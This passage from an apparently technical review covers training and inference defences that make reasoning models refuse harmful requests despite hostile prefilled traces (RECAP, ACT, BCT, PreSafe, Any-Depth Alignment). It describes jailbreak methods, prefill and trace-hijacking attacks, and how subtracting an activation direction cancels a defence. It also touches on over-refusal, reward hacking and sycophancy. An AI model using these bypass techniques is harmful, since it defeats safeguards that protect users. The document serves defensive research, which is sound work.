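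The same pattern held in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from the weakest model's reasoning. The weakest model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning. The models seem to follow whatever reasoning is in their trace, on any subject.

### How RECAP trains recovery

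Peng and colleagues attribute this to a gap in ordinary reinforcement learning. A model earns rewards for good answers that it reaches from its own reasoning, so it gets little practice with reasoning that starts out wrong. RECAP inserts such reasoning during training, using "counter-aligned" prefills that point away from the rewarded answer.

For harmful requests, the prefills came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has weak safety training. It generated several traces per request, and a safety classifier picked out an unsafe one. For harmless requests, the researchers first fine-tuned the same model on safety examples alone, until it tended to refuse almost anything, and then used its over-cautious reasoning. In the main experiments, only half of the safety-related requests carried a 500-word prefill, and the rest had none, so the model being trained also learned to begin its own reasoning.

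The model being trained writes 16 continuations for each request. Each receives a reward Rᵢ, which the method compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

This quantity, the advantage, is positive for continuations that did better than average. Training then maximizes

J = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ ) ]

ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t of continuation i, divided by the token's probability when the model generated it. J increases when tokens with a positive advantage become more likely or tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. The clip function limits how much a single round of updates can change the model. Apart from the prefills, this method is the same as DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. DAPO is also the baseline in the experiments.

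The sum over t starts at the first token after the prefill, and N counts only the tokens from there on. The model didn't generate the prefill, and all 16 continuations share it, so it can't account for differences in their rewards. AdvChain directly trains the model to write text like the prefill, and leaving the prefill out of the sum avoids this.

The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. After an unsafe prefill, part of the reasoning trace is unsafe however the model continues, so scoring the whole trace would penalize even a perfect recovery. Most existing training systems also score only the answer. For harmful requests, a safety classifier provides the reward. For harmless ones, a language model gives 1 point for helping, 0.5 if the outcome is unclear and 0 for refusing.

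### One training step

Suppose a user asks how to shoot a portrait at night. The over-cautious prefill takes "shoot" as a reference to a weapon and concludes that the request is dangerous. To keep the numbers small, suppose the model writes 4 continuations instead of 16.

Three of the four continuations accept the prefill's reading of the question and refuse, so they receive a reward of 0. The fourth correctly treats the question as one about photography and explains exposure times and tripods, so it receives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the helpful continuation an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each refusal an advantage of about −0.58.

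The update makes every token of the helpful continuation more likely, including the words where the reasoning turned around. If the model had given the first of those words a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases once that probability reaches 0.128. The update also makes tokens in the three refusals less likely, and the objective stops rewarding decreases once a token falls to 0.8 times its old probability. The calculation excludes the prefill's tokens.

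If all four continuations had refused, every reward would have been 0 and the method would have dropped the request from that step. It also drops a request when all four do well. RECAP can only strengthen recoveries that occur, so it needs a model that already recovers sometimes. The method handles harmful requests the same way, except that the prefill leans towards compliance and the safe answer earns the reward.

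### Main results

The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that invite over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefills. The test prefills came from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the training prefills came from a different model. WildJailbreak and FORTRESS contain disguised harmful requests, and FORTRESS also has a harmless set. In each pair, the first figure is for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the second for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

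| Test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, StrongREJECT | 57.83 / 68.69 | 96.81 / 99.04 | 99.68 / 99.04 |
| Safety score, StrongREJECT with unsafe prefill | 45.05 / 49.20 | 79.23 / 80.51 | 98.70 / 98.08 |
| Safety score, WildJailbreak | 24.40 / 34.40 | 72.90 / 77.60 | 88.75 / 91.65 |
| Safety score, FORTRESS | 60.83 / 57.91 | 68.86 / 67.85 | 86.84 / 80.17 |
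| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 90.40 / 96.00 | 78.00 / 96.80 | 91.87 / 96.80 |
| Harmless requests answered, FORTRESS | 90.00 / 95.00 | 82.80 / 95.00 | 91.80 / 97.60 |
| Mathematics, MATH500 | 81.00 / 86.40 | 82.20 / 88.80 | 83.60 / 90.00 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 70.00 / 86.67 | 66.67 / 86.67 | 70.00 / 86.67 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated harmful answers to direct harmful requests, but about one in five requests with prefilled reasoning still produced one. RECAP reduced that to between 1% and 2%. It also helped with disguised requests, where the attacker had not written any of the reasoning.

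The paper's headline results are relative gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on disguised ones and 7.8% on harmless ones, averaged over the tests and the two models. In percentage points, they are about 10, 15 and 6. Nearly all of the gain on direct requests comes from the prefilled test.

Recovery sometimes began late in the trace. In the prefilled test, the model first showed signs of reconsidering in the first quarter of its own reasoning in 31% of cases and in the last quarter in 12%. If it had learned only to spot where the inserted text ends, these signs should have clustered at the start. On WildJailbreak, without prefill, the model trained with RECAP reconsidered in 74% of traces, compared with 44% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

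Attacks on the request itself still succeeded more often than attacks on the reasoning. The researchers tested three kinds that the model hadn't been trained on: requests disguised as programming tasks, requests hidden in innocent scenarios, and text that an automated search had optimized using the model's weights. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RECAP raised safety scores from 52–71 to 79–88, which means that 12% to 21% of these attacks still worked.

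The claim that RECAP reduces over-refusal rests mainly on the Llama model. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the share of XSTest requests that this model answered from 90% to 78%, while with RECAP the share was 92%. But when the researchers left the mathematics problems out of training, the share stayed at 90% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The baseline therefore differed by 12 points between the two set-ups, almost as much as RECAP's 14-point improvement over it. The results support the more modest claim that RECAP adds protection without adding over-refusal. That is still unusual, since all six reasoning defences compared in *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made models less willing to answer harmless requests.

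Performance on mathematics was no worse with RECAP than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over three training runs, the Llama model averaged 84.3 on MATH500 with RECAP and 83.1 without it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 66.67 and 70.00 in the table is one problem.

### Share, length and source of the prefills

To find out which features of the prefills matter, Peng and colleagues retrained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 2,000 safety-related requests, with prefills on the harmful ones only.

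| Prefills in training | Safety score, unsafe prefill | Safety score, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| On 25% of harmful requests | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| On 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| On 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| On 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |
| 100 words long | 92.97 | 73.85 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 92.00 |
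| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.80 |

Training with prefills on a small share of harmful requests protected the model against prefills, but not against disguised requests. At a 25% share, its score on disguised requests was slightly below the baseline. With prefills on every harmful request, the model was never trained to start its own reasoning about one, and its score on disguised requests dropped again. Longer prefills helped up to about 500 words. At 700 words, the model answered fewer harmless requests.

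The source of the prefills mattered most. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained on the same harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, safe reasoning or no prefill. When tested under an unsafe prefill, the model trained with unsafe prefills had a safety score of 96.81, compared with 57.83 for safe prefills and 82.42 for none. On WildJailbreak, the scores were 89.50, 33.85 and 63.40, in the same order. Training with safe prefills was much worse than training with none because a safe prefill already leads to a safe answer. The model earns the reward by going along with the prefill, and a hostile trace exploits that habit.

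Other training choices mattered less. For training Qwen3-4B, prefills from a small Llama model worked as well as prefills from a Qwen model. Replacing the classifier's graded reward with a simple safe-or-unsafe label left the prefilled score at 96.49 but lowered the WildJailbreak score from 88.75 to 82.15.

### Replaced traces and repeated resets

An attacker who knows that a model has learned to recover can try to stop it from doing so. Peng and colleagues designed two tests of such attempts.

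The first test replaces the whole trace, so the model has to begin its answer immediately after the hostile text, with no reasoning of its own. After RECAP training, safety scores were 98.08 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 96.49 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, compared with 70.29 and 73.48 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The RECAP-trained models gave 6 and 11 harmful answers to 313 requests. RECAP rewarded the models for recovering through their own reasoning, yet most of the protection remains when they can't reason at all. Some of what they learned must therefore act at the start of the answer. The test did not also prefill the answer, which would remove that chance to recover.

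In the second test, the model is allowed to recover, then told to disregard what it has written before the hostile reasoning is inserted again. After one, two and three rounds, the safety scores were 98.72, 98.08 and 97.44 with RECAP, and 79.23, 70.29 and 69.65 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The decline with RECAP was small, about two more harmful answers per round, but had not levelled off by the third.

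Both tests are adaptive in that they target the recovery behaviour, but the inserted reasoning was not adapted to the model being tested. In the reset test, it came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as before, and nobody searched for traces that the model being tested fails to recover from.

### Results from other groups

Two other groups have retrained models with RECAP as a baseline for their own methods. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that fixed prefills cover only a few of the ways reasoning can go wrong. In their method, a classifier checks the model's own traces during training and cuts each one where it first becomes unsafe. They then train the model to recover from that point. The table gives safety scores on WildJailbreak and on hijacked traces from H-CoT, an attack that introduces the harmful aim gradually and makes it seem less serious than it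 is.

| Model and test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, H-CoT | 3.0 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, H-CoT | 1.0 | 10.5 | 37.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, RECAP scored below ordinary reinforcement learning on five of six safety tests. Peng and colleagues had found a gain of about 10 points on WildJailbreak with the smaller Qwen3-4B. The difference suggests that the benefit depends on the model and the set-up. It doesn't refute the original result, because the two groups used different training data and researchers who present a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully.

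The H-CoT scores are more worrying because RECAP gave almost no protection against these subtle traces, and even Self-ReSET failed on most of them. A model that has learned to reject openly harmful reasoning may not recognize harmful reasoning that looks responsible.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, obtained better H-CoT scores for RECAP on two other models (50 and 56). They also reproduced RECAP's central result, with 99.4% of final answers safe after an unsafe prefill on an 8-billion-parameter model and 99.0% on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

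The traces were less safe than the answers. Only 57.8% and 70.9% of them contained a sentence identifying the harm and rejecting it. In 29% and 19% of cases, the trace and the answer differed in safety, nearly always with an unsafe trace before a safe answer. This might not matter much on a hosted service that hides the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the trace, so harmful details there are as useful to an attacker as details in the answer.

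This is a cost of rewarding only the final answer. Zhou and colleagues propose a method called SARA, which splits the reward for harmful requests in two:

R = ½ · R(trace) · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R(answer)

R(trace) and R(answer) are scores from a safety classifier. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that recognizes the harm and turns away from it, counting from 0. In a trace of 20 sentences, a turn at position 5 multiplies the trace score by 0.75. If no sentence does this, the first half of the reward is 0.

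The share of traces with such a sentence rose to 75.1% and 77.0%. The share of safe answers fell slightly, to 97.4% and 95.9%. That is about 8 and 13 harmful answers out of 313, roughly four times as many as with RECAP. Rewarding the trace could also make the model's reasoning obfuscated, as happened during training in earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite, so a cleaner trace isn't proof of safer reasoning. Wei and colleagues also reward the reasoning, but they tested their method only against attacks in the request, so it's unknown how it handles a hostile trace.

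### How far the evidence reaches

Human ratings reduce the concern about RECAP's use of an AI judge, GPT-4o. Three people rated 250 of the answers and found 82.0% safe after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.8% safe after RECAP. GPT-4o rated 82.4% and 93.6% of the same answers safe. GPT-4o also played no part in the training reward, so the model can't have learned to tailor its answers to this judge's ratings.

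The small number of test requests is a more serious limitation. A safety score of 98.70 on StrongREJECT corresponds to about 4 harmful answers out of 313, and with so few failures, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%. The scores also describe a typical answer, and none of the RECAP tests measured how often repeated sampling produces a harmful one.

The largest model trained in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models. The largest model tested with swapped traces lost the most, so larger models would not necessarily do better.

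No test of AdvChain or RECAP included an attacker who edits the weights. Neither method includes anything to make the recovery behaviour hard to remove. The nearest evidence is from Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make their recovery-trained Llama 2 model unsafe. None of these papers includes a test of whether a model still recovers after direction removal.

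## Training experiments: settling the refusal before reasoning begins

RECAP teaches a model to recover after hostile reasoning. Other researchers try to settle the refusal earlier, at the tokens that open the model's turn. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of the trace, so there is already a signal to strengthen. The main method is consistency training.

### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

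Many models refuse a plain harmful request but comply when the same request is presented as role-play or given a professional pretext. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. The training targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write example refusals.

The output version is called bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. The model first responds to the plain request c, which gives a response y. Fine-tuning then makes y more likely after the disguised request w, by minimizing

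L(BCT) = −log P(y | w)

In a reasoning model, y includes the whole trace, so the model learns to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning along with the refusal. This can make traces less informative. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used BCT to train two models to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint still changed the answer, the models mentioned it less often than before training.

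### Matching activations at six tokens

Activation consistency training, or ACT, compares a model's internal states instead of its text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* after an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised this to only 65%, which is a reason to train on all layers.

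Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied ACT to reasoning models. Their loss is

L(ACT) = E[ Σₗ Σₜ ‖h(w)[l, t] − h₀(c)[l, t]‖² ]

Here h(w)[l, t] is the activation at layer l and token t when the model being trained reads the disguised request. The target, h₀(c)[l, t], is the corresponding activation when the original, frozen model reads the plain request. If the two were (1, 2) and (3, 1), this layer and token would add 2² + 1² = 5 to the loss.

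The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. A plain request and its disguised version rarely end in the same words, so about six tokens remain: the markers that close the user's turn, the assistant header and the tokens that open the trace. ACT therefore needs no example traces, and the compute it uses doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

A second term protects ordinary behaviour:

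L(total) = L(harmful) + λ · L(benign)

L(benign) is the same loss on harmless requests, each paired with itself. It starts at zero and rises if training moves the model's activations on these requests away from their original values. Its weight, λ, was 1 in the experiments on harmful requests.

ACT can be expected to help against hostile traces because a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so text inserted after the header can't change the activations at the header. Whatever ACT has taught the model to compute there remains available at every later token. But the disguised request and the hostile trace are also available at later tokens, so only a test can show which has more influence on the output.

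### Results on disguised requests

Shah and colleagues trained each of five reasoning models on about 100 pairs of harmful requests, with a plain and a disguised version in each pair, plus 100 harmless requests. ACT and BCT used the same pairs. One test used fixed disguises for 98 new requests. For the other, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request, and it counted as successful on that request if any attempt worked. Each cell below gives figures for no defence, BCT and ACT, in that order.

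| Model | Attack success rate, fixed disguises | Attack success rate, adaptive attacker | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2% / 0.0% / 4.5% | 94% / 1% / 1% | 83.1% / 80.7% / 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% / 18.4% / 0.0% | 100% / 30% / 0% | 80.3% / 79.3% / 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% / 51.0% / 2.4% | 100% / 36% / 14% | 60.9% / 58.8% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% / 14.3% / 11.2% | 88% / 57% / 33% | 69.6% / 69.2% / 66.9% |
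| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% / 0.0% / 1.0% | 97% / 15% / 0% | 75.9% / 73.5% / 70.1% |

Against the adaptive attacker, ACT beat BCT on four models and tied on gpt-oss-20b. These are strong results for so little training data, and allowing 40 attempts makes the test much harder than allowing one. However, the attacker wasn't the strongest possible. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it broke 36% of requests in 40 attempts each, while the fixed disguises broke 51% in a single attempt.

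ACT lowered general-knowledge scores more than BCT on every model, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points compared with 0.4 to 2.4. With ACT, Phi-4-reasoning fell from 75.9% to 70.1%, and gpt-oss-20b had the largest drop. Some of the drop may not be lost knowledge, because a question also counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

Irpan and colleagues had found BCT stronger than ACT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, the attack success rate was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, though the ACT model answered more harmless requests (88.3% against 75.5%). Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal in their own results to reasoning, since a model trained with BCT must now learn to imitate long traces. But they also tuned the size of ACT's weight changes for each model while using largely the same BCT recipe for all of them, which may account for part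 of the gap.

Shah and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for the models they trained to resist disguised requests. MMLU shows that the models still answer ordinary questions, but it doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which every consistency method tested, including ACT and BCT, also made models use helpful hints less. A model that learns to ignore the text wrapped around a request might also ignore context that makes the request legitimate, and refuse it.

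### Compliant reasoning from the undefended model

To test whether the refusal survives hostile reasoning, Shah and colleagues saved the undefended model's reasoning traces from disguised requests it had answered. They inserted each trace as the reasoning of the defended version of the same model, marked it as finished, and let the model write only the answer. Models trained with ACT refused at least 98% of the time in all five cases. Most of the models trained with BCT stopped refusing.

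They then made the test harder on Qwen3-8B. In one version, they left the trace open so that the model could continue it. The ACT model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused 95% of the time. In the other version, they inserted the complete trace and the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the model refused all 82 requests. With a sample that size, a true failure rate of up to about 4% is still plausible.

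The inserted traces made the test demanding in one respect, because they came from the same model before its defence training and so resembled text the defended model might have written. Macar and colleagues found that such text influences a model more than other text does. But nobody searched for traces that ACT-trained models fail to resist. The researchers also counted refusals with a simple heuristic rather than the classifier they used for the disguised requests. The 342 tokens of continued reasoning may themselves contain harmful detail.

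An experiment on models without reasoning traces at first seems to contradict these results. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the models on prefilled answers and measured how much a prefill raised compliance with 50 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |

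ACT failed here because a prefill comes after the shared tokens and leaves their activations unchanged. Those activations already match with and without the prefill, so the loss gives the model nothing to learn. ACT might resist a hostile trace for the same reason. Gautam and colleagues also used a different form of BCT, which trained the model at every token of the prefill to predict what it would have said without one. This is similar to Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

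The two sets of results are compatible. BCT can protect against inserted text if its training examples contain such text, and Shah and colleagues' examples did not. ACT can't learn from inserted text, so any protection against it has to carry over from training on disguised requests. The protection did carry over in all five reasoning models, but it may not in every model.

None of the five models that Shah and colleagues used is R1-distilled. R1-distilled models would be a harder test, because *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B decides whether to refuse while it writes the trace. In three of the five models, Ri and colleagues could already predict refusal from the first token. ACT may work well on those three because it strengthens a decision that they already make early.

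### When the plain request already succeeds

Consistency training depends on the model behaving well when asked plainly. If it answers a harmful request that is put plainly, it learns to answer the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain version. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT, on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), but they worsened sycophancy (agreeing with a mistaken user) more often than they reduced it. The training tends to reinforce whichever behaviour is already stable.

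The method is of limited use on models with weak safety training, because they have few refusals to copy. In Peng and colleagues' tests, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave unsafe answers to most plain harmful requests.

PreSafe, the method in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, avoids the problem by learning from a safer teacher. This can be the same model with its reasoning switched off, since the R1-distilled models refuse much more reliably in that mode. A small classifier learns from the teacher's decisions and gives each request a refusal probability p′. During training, a temporary layer reads the reasoning model's activations before the trace begins and produces its own estimate p. The loss is

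L = L(task) + λ · CE(p, p′)

L(task) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on direct refusals of harmful requests and reasoned answers to harmless ones. CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when p equals p′. The temporary layer is removed at the end of training, so a user has no separate component to switch off.

WildJailbreak's disguised requests succeeded against R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 64.4% of the time before training, 53.6% after training with L(task) alone and 18.8% after training with both terms. Supervising the early decision produced most of the reduction. However, the model's refusal rate on everyday harmless requests rose from 4.0% to 11.4%. In the main tests, attackers manipulated only the request, so the results don't show whether PreSafe withstands a hostile trace.

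### The ACT direction

Shah and colleagues also examined what ACT changes inside a model. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the ACT-trained model's activations and the undefended model's at the shared tokens, then scaled the result to length one:

d[l] = normalize( E[ h(ACT)[l, t] − h(base)[l, t] ] )

They then added this ACT direction to the undefended model's activations while it ran, or subtracted it from the defended model's. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the share of disguised harmful requests refused, and the last gives the share of harmless requests refused.

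| Model | Undefended, direction added | ACT-trained, direction subtracted | Undefended, direction added, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moderate push | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, strong push | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.7% | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.2% | Unusable output | Unusable output |

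On the two Qwen3 models, the defence amounts to a roughly linear shift. Adding the shift makes the undefended model refuse, and subtracting it makes the defended model comply. The researchers read samples of these answers and confirmed they were harmful. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Phi-4-reasoning left a moderate share of its answers empty, and subtracting the shift from Gemma-4-E4B did not undo the defence at the strength tested.

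An attacker might not be able to repeat this experiment, because calculating the ACT direction requires the undefended model and a developer could release only the defended one. Anyone who had the undefended model would have no need to attack the defended version. Ordinary direction removal is the more realistic threat because it requires only the released weights, but Shah and colleagues did not test it. Still, a defence that one direction per layer can cancel is unlikely to resist an attacker who edits activations, even if it resists hostile text well.

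Other training methods share this weakness. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares several ways of training refusal in four model families and finds that all but one leave the original refusal direction working. Gautam and colleagues studied models trained against sycophancy and found that BCT and ACT shift activations in different directions, but for both methods, blocking the shift at any single middle layer removed nearly all of its effect. For refusal to survive such edits, a model has to be trained specifically to withstand them.

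Shah and colleagues name two further gaps. They didn't test attacks that use the model's gradients to calculate which changes to the input would most weaken a refusal, and they say it is unclear how the defended models behave after further fine-tuning. Both gaps matter for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can compute gradients and fine-tune the model.

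## Inference experiments: re-checking the answer while it is written

ACT trains the model to settle on a refusal at the assistant header, before any inserted text begins. Any-Depth Alignment, published in October 2025, reuses the header tokens later in the turn without changing the model's weights. The software that runs the model inserts a fresh header at intervals, so that the model evaluates the unfinished answer as if it were about to start a new reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested the method against prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, far longer than those in the original tests of recovery training.

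### Lookahead and probe

In the lookahead version, the software pauses at checkpoints, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the answer so far. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

Suppose an attacker prefills the first 60 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model adds 40 more before the first checkpoint. The header inserted there puts the model back at the start of a reply, where it is much more likely to refuse than in mid-sentence. If it refuses, the attacker gets only those 40 tokens from the model instead of full instructions.

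In the probe version, the model reads the inserted header but writes nothing after it. A probe classifies the activation at one header token in a middle layer, and the software stops the answer if the classification is harmful. To fit a probe for each model, the researchers used about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers, each cut to 500 tokens, and inserted a header every 25 tokens, which gave about 660,000 examples.

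The lookahead version works only if the model would still refuse, whereas the probe needs only a readable sign of harm. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, lookahead performed poorly but the probe caught nearly all harmful prefills. The same model shows the refusal cliff, a sharp drop in the refusal signal just before the answer.

### Why the header carries the signal

Zhang and colleagues attribute the signal to ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse at the start of its turn, right after the header. Over many examples, the model learns to gather the evidence for refusing at those tokens. A header inserted later triggers the same computation, which can now also use the harmful text written so far. The activation at an ordinary answer token instead mainly helps to predict the next word, which in a harmful answer usually continues the harmful text.

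Their measurements fit this account. At the start of the answer, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped, which may be why disguised requests get through. As the answers grew longer, the two groups separated at the inserted headers but became harder to tell apart at the last answer token. Probes on header tokens classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly across model families and consistently beat probes on answer tokens. A single header token worked much better than an inserted line break, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the signal.

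*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines why prefills work. A short affirmative opening cut refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the request, which the prefill can't affect, still classified those requests as harmful. Kwon then stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill, which reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25% in a base model without safety training. This suggests that prefills work largely because language models continue whatever text they are given, and that a new header interrupts that continuation.

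Another of Kwon's results is a reason for caution about the lookahead version. Replacing the activations at the start of the answer with average activations from either harmful or harmless requests restored refusal completely. Almost any strong disruption may return a model to its usual refusal, so a refusal after an inserted header doesn't prove that the model has evaluated the text before the header.

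### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

Well-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them. Its answers to requests from four standard test sets averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers inserted the opening of each answer into nine open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

Without a defence, a 25-token prefill cut refusals on one test set from nearly 100% to below 10%. With the probe, the refusal rate stayed near 100% in all nine models at every prefill length. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token prefill, as a range over the four test sets. It also shows how often each check flagged harmless requests from XSTest.

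| Defence | Harmful answers refused or flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | No check |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | No check |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate guard model | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, lookahead | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
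| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The lookahead version detected fewer harmful answers than simply asking the model, but raised fewer false alarms. It also worked on a hosted model whose activations the researchers couldn't read. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, and an approximation of the inserted header raised refusals to at least 90% at all prefill lengths.

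### How recovery training fades with length

The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues contained at most 100 harmful tokens. Gemma-2-9B, trained this way, refused about 90% of the time after a prefill of 100 tokens and 47–61% of the time after one of 500. The ability to recover extends to prefills longer than those in training, but it weakens.

Recovery from hostile reasoning also weakens as the inserted reasoning gets longer. In the Self-ReSET experiments, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made models continue from unsafe reasoning traces collected using disguised requests. As the inserted part grew from 50 tokens to the whole trace, the safety score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 38.9 to 14.5 with RECAP and from 74.8 to 39.7 with Self-ReSET. The paper describes Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across lengths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, whose score fell only from 87.7 to 81.1, but not for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

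Prefill length can't explain RECAP's low score at 50 tokens, because Peng and colleagues trained it on 500-word prefills. The kind of text and its position also matter. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful openings sharply reduced the success of prefills of 25 to 100 tokens, but helped much less when the harmful passage appeared elsewhere in the answer. With a check that runs throughout the answer, developers don't have to anticipate the length or position of the hostile text.

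### What counted as a refusal

The first two rows of the table, for the undefended and recovery-trained models, use a different measure from the rest. The researchers let each of these models write 50 more tokens and searched those tokens for refusal phrases. In the other rows, a guard model or probe only had to flag the text.

A 50-token window misses late recoveries. The ACT-trained model, for example, followed inserted reasoning for hundreds of tokens before refusing, and a similar delay in an answer would count here as a failure. This is partly justified, since a refusal after several hundred tokens of harmful instructions comes too late.

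Keyword searches also miscount in both directions. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that says sorry about the patient's discomfort and then offers advice, which a keyword filter would count as a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the opposite error, in which nonsense counts as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. Kwon also used keywords, but then checked the content and found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text. The near-zero refusal rates for undefended models are therefore probably about right, but the 47–61% for recovery training is less certain.

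A separate problem with the probe's near-perfect score is that all the harmful answers in its training data came from the same fine-tuned GPT model that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless answers came from other sources. A probe that had only learned to recognize that model's style could therefore do well on the long-prefill test, and would also raise few false alarms on harmless answers written by Gemma.

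Attacks that change only the request are a better check on this, because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. Zhang and colleagues ran four such attacks on five models, with a check every 25 tokens. The probe reduced average attack success rates from 47–98% without a defence to 1.5–5.0% on one test set, and from 44–93% to 3.5–8.0% on the other. It must therefore detect more than one model's style. However, Granite Guardian had a lower average attack success rate than the probe in nine of the ten comparisons, so the probe's lead on long prefills did not extend to these attacks.

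None of these attacks was designed to evade the probe. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work in which attackers systematically bypassed activation-reading defences by optimizing against them.

### False alarms and cost

A check that runs many times has many chances to stop a harmless answer. With a check every 25 tokens, a 1,000-token answer gets 40 of them. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of such answers would be stopped:

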